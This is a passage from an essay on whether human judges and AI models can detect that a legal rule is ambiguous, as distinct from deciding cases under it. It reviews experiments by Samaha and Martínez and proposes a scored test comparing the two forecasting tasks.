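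Samaha's own experiment gives cleaner evidence. Samaha gave 102 appellate judges, most of them fairly new to their posts, two invented cases. In one, an employer refused to pay hourly workers for the time they took off to vote, and the workers relied on a law against "penalizing" voters by reducing their wages. Half of the judges also read that a government agency supported the workers. As under Chevron, these judges had to rate the statute's clarity without considering the agency's view, and could defer to the agency only if the statute was unclear.

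Judges who had not seen the agency's view gave the text an average clarity rating of 2.94, on a scale from 1 (totally unclear) to 5 (totally clear), while those who had seen it gave an average of 3.50. Knowing an official answer apparently made the text seem clearer, even to professionals who were trying to ignore it. In the other case, a trade name dispute in which some judges saw legislative history, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Nobody seems to have tested whether models behave the same way, but if they do, an organisation should ask them to forecast disagreement before asking for the answer.

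The judges who saw no extra material gave nearly the same ratings to the contested case as to the one on which they mostly agreed, a result Samaha was not looking for.

| Case | Average clarity rating | Judges' decisions | Entropy of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade name | 3.14 | 88% to 12% | 0.53 bits |
| Pay for voting time | 2.94 | 61% to 39% | 0.96 bits |

In the voting case, 31 judges rated the statute at least "somewhat clear", but about 20 of them found for the workers and 11 for the employer. Two cases cannot establish how good judges are at noticing unclear rules, and the question concerned each judge's own impression. Still, the result fits the student surveys, in which people's impressions of a text poorly predicted how others would read it.

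Garner describes the same pattern in appeals. A trial court holds that a text unambiguously means one thing, the next court reverses because it unambiguously means another, and the highest court finds a third meaning just as plain. At most one court could have been right about the meaning, but all three failed to notice that the text could mislead careful readers. Garner suspects that they had little wish to notice, because admitting ambiguity shows that the judge is making a choice.

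Forecasts of other people's views are more accurate than these impressions when forecasters are rewarded for accuracy. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, collected 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text, and had 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people choose between the competing readings. On average, 75 to 80 per cent favoured the same reading, so a fifth to a quarter disagreed even in cases that courts had called plain. The courts had chosen the more popular reading in about 80 per cent of the disputes. Lawyers with a financial incentive to predict what most other lawyers would say were right about as often.

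Martínez also tested AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, which predicted the popular reading about as reliably as the judges had chosen it. The models' estimates of how readers would divide were far more accurate when they reported probabilities directly than when Martínez asked them the same yes-or-no question many times. This suggests that repeated questioning can miss information a model has about a likely dispute. The estimates also improved after the models saw a few examples of how people had voted. But the 80 per cent figures measure success at picking the more popular reading, which a judge or model could do well without being able to tell a close case from an easy one.

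### Close cases and borderline ones

Which forecast is easier also depends on the case. Suppose the warden can estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of officials who would call something a vehicle. A case counts as contested if that share is between 25 and 75 per cent.

| True share who say "vehicle" | Possible estimates | Can the warden tell which side has a majority? | Can the warden tell whether the case is contested? |
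|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85–100% | Yes | Yes, it is not |
| 72% | 62–82% | Yes | Not always |
| 52% | 42–62% | Not always | Yes, it is |

In the evenly balanced case, noticing the dispute is easier than predicting its outcome. When the majority is 72 per cent, predicting the outcome is easier, because the majority is obvious but the label "contested" depends on a cutoff that someone chose. Noticing disputes will therefore look easy in an organisation whose cases are mostly very clear or very close, and hard in one with many lopsided disputes, even if both use the same model.

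How well a model needs to detect contested cases also depends on which errors matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are contested, and a model flags 40 of those and 95 of the others. If each review counts as a loss of 1 and each contested case decided without review counts as a loss of 20, the model's 135 flags and ten misses give a total loss of 335, compared with 1,000 for a model that never flags anything. The model is therefore very useful for choosing cases to review. But if the town published the 135 flagged cases as a list of cases on which the rule gives no agreed answer, about 70 per cent of the entries would be wrong.

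Noticing that a rule is unclear seems easier in practice than resolving it, partly because a system that escalates cases can tolerate many false alarms. A system that resolves cases has less room for error, because wrongly letting a car into a park or turning away a pram affects someone directly. A system that certifies cases as indeterminate can't tolerate many false alarms either, and it must also meet Dworkin's demand for an argument that the case really is indeterminate.

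### A test that would compare the two

No published study appears to have tested the same model on the same cases for both noticing that a rule is unclear and resolving it. The nearest evidence comes from *QuestBench*, which found that solving a problem and spotting its missing fact are partly separate skills, but it did not test unclear rules.

1. Collect about 400 new cases under written rules, so that no model has seen their outcomes in training. Include ordinary cases as well as appeals, because a collection of appeals would contain too few easy ones.
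2. Give 20 experts the rule, its purpose, any earlier rulings and the facts. Each one decides alone, may mark both answers as acceptable, and gives reasons. Drop any case in which they report that important facts are missing.
3. Have a separate authority hear arguments for both sides and decide each case without seeing the experts' votes. Otherwise the final answer might simply copy the majority.
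4. Give the model the same materials. In one session, ask what share of the experts chose each answer. In another, ask for the probability that the authority decided each way.
5. Ask other experts to make the same two forecasts, as a standard for the model to approach.

The choice of experts would affect the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?* suggests that one judge should give weight to another's vote only if they share relevant parts of an approach to interpretation. Someone who reads rules strictly by their text learns little about that text from a colleague who reads them by their purpose. The researchers should therefore record each expert's approach and check whether the split persists among experts who share one. The split would be real for the town either way, since the town has officials of both kinds, but announcing an approach might settle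 it only if it came from a difference in approach.

The two raw scores would not be comparable. A natural measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The authority's decision is all or nothing, so even a perfect forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance to an event that happens 60 per cent of the time has an average error of 0.24. The experts' shares mostly lie between the extremes, and errors on them are naturally smaller. Each error therefore needs a baseline, such as the error from giving the average answer every time, and the result needs rescaling:

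score = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − experts' error).

A score of 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, and a score of 1 means it matched the expert forecasters.

| Forecast | Baseline error | Experts' error | Model's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the experts divided | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| What the authority decided | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

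After the errors are rescaled, the model is about equally good at noticing that a rule is unclear and at resolving it, although its raw errors are almost five times as large for resolving.

Two further baselines would show where any success came from. The first predicts that the experts will split whenever the model's probability for the final answer is close to 50 per cent. If asking the model directly whether the experts will split does no better, the model has no separate ability to notice disputes and is only reporting its own doubt. The second predicts a split from how vague the rule sounds, since models that rated university policies directly seem to have relied on tone. The researchers should also report scores separately for nearly even, lopsided and almost unanimous cases, because an overall average would depend on how many of each they collected.

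This test would show which forecast is easier for a given model and set of rules. It could not score a model's claim that a case has no answer, because nobody has a list of such cases. The researchers could get closer to scoring such claims by letting the experts read one another's reasons and vote again. Some disagreements would end once a few experts learned of a ruling or a reading they had missed. Any disagreement that remained would be stronger evidence that the case is indeterminate, and predicting which disagreements remain would be more useful than predicting the first vote.
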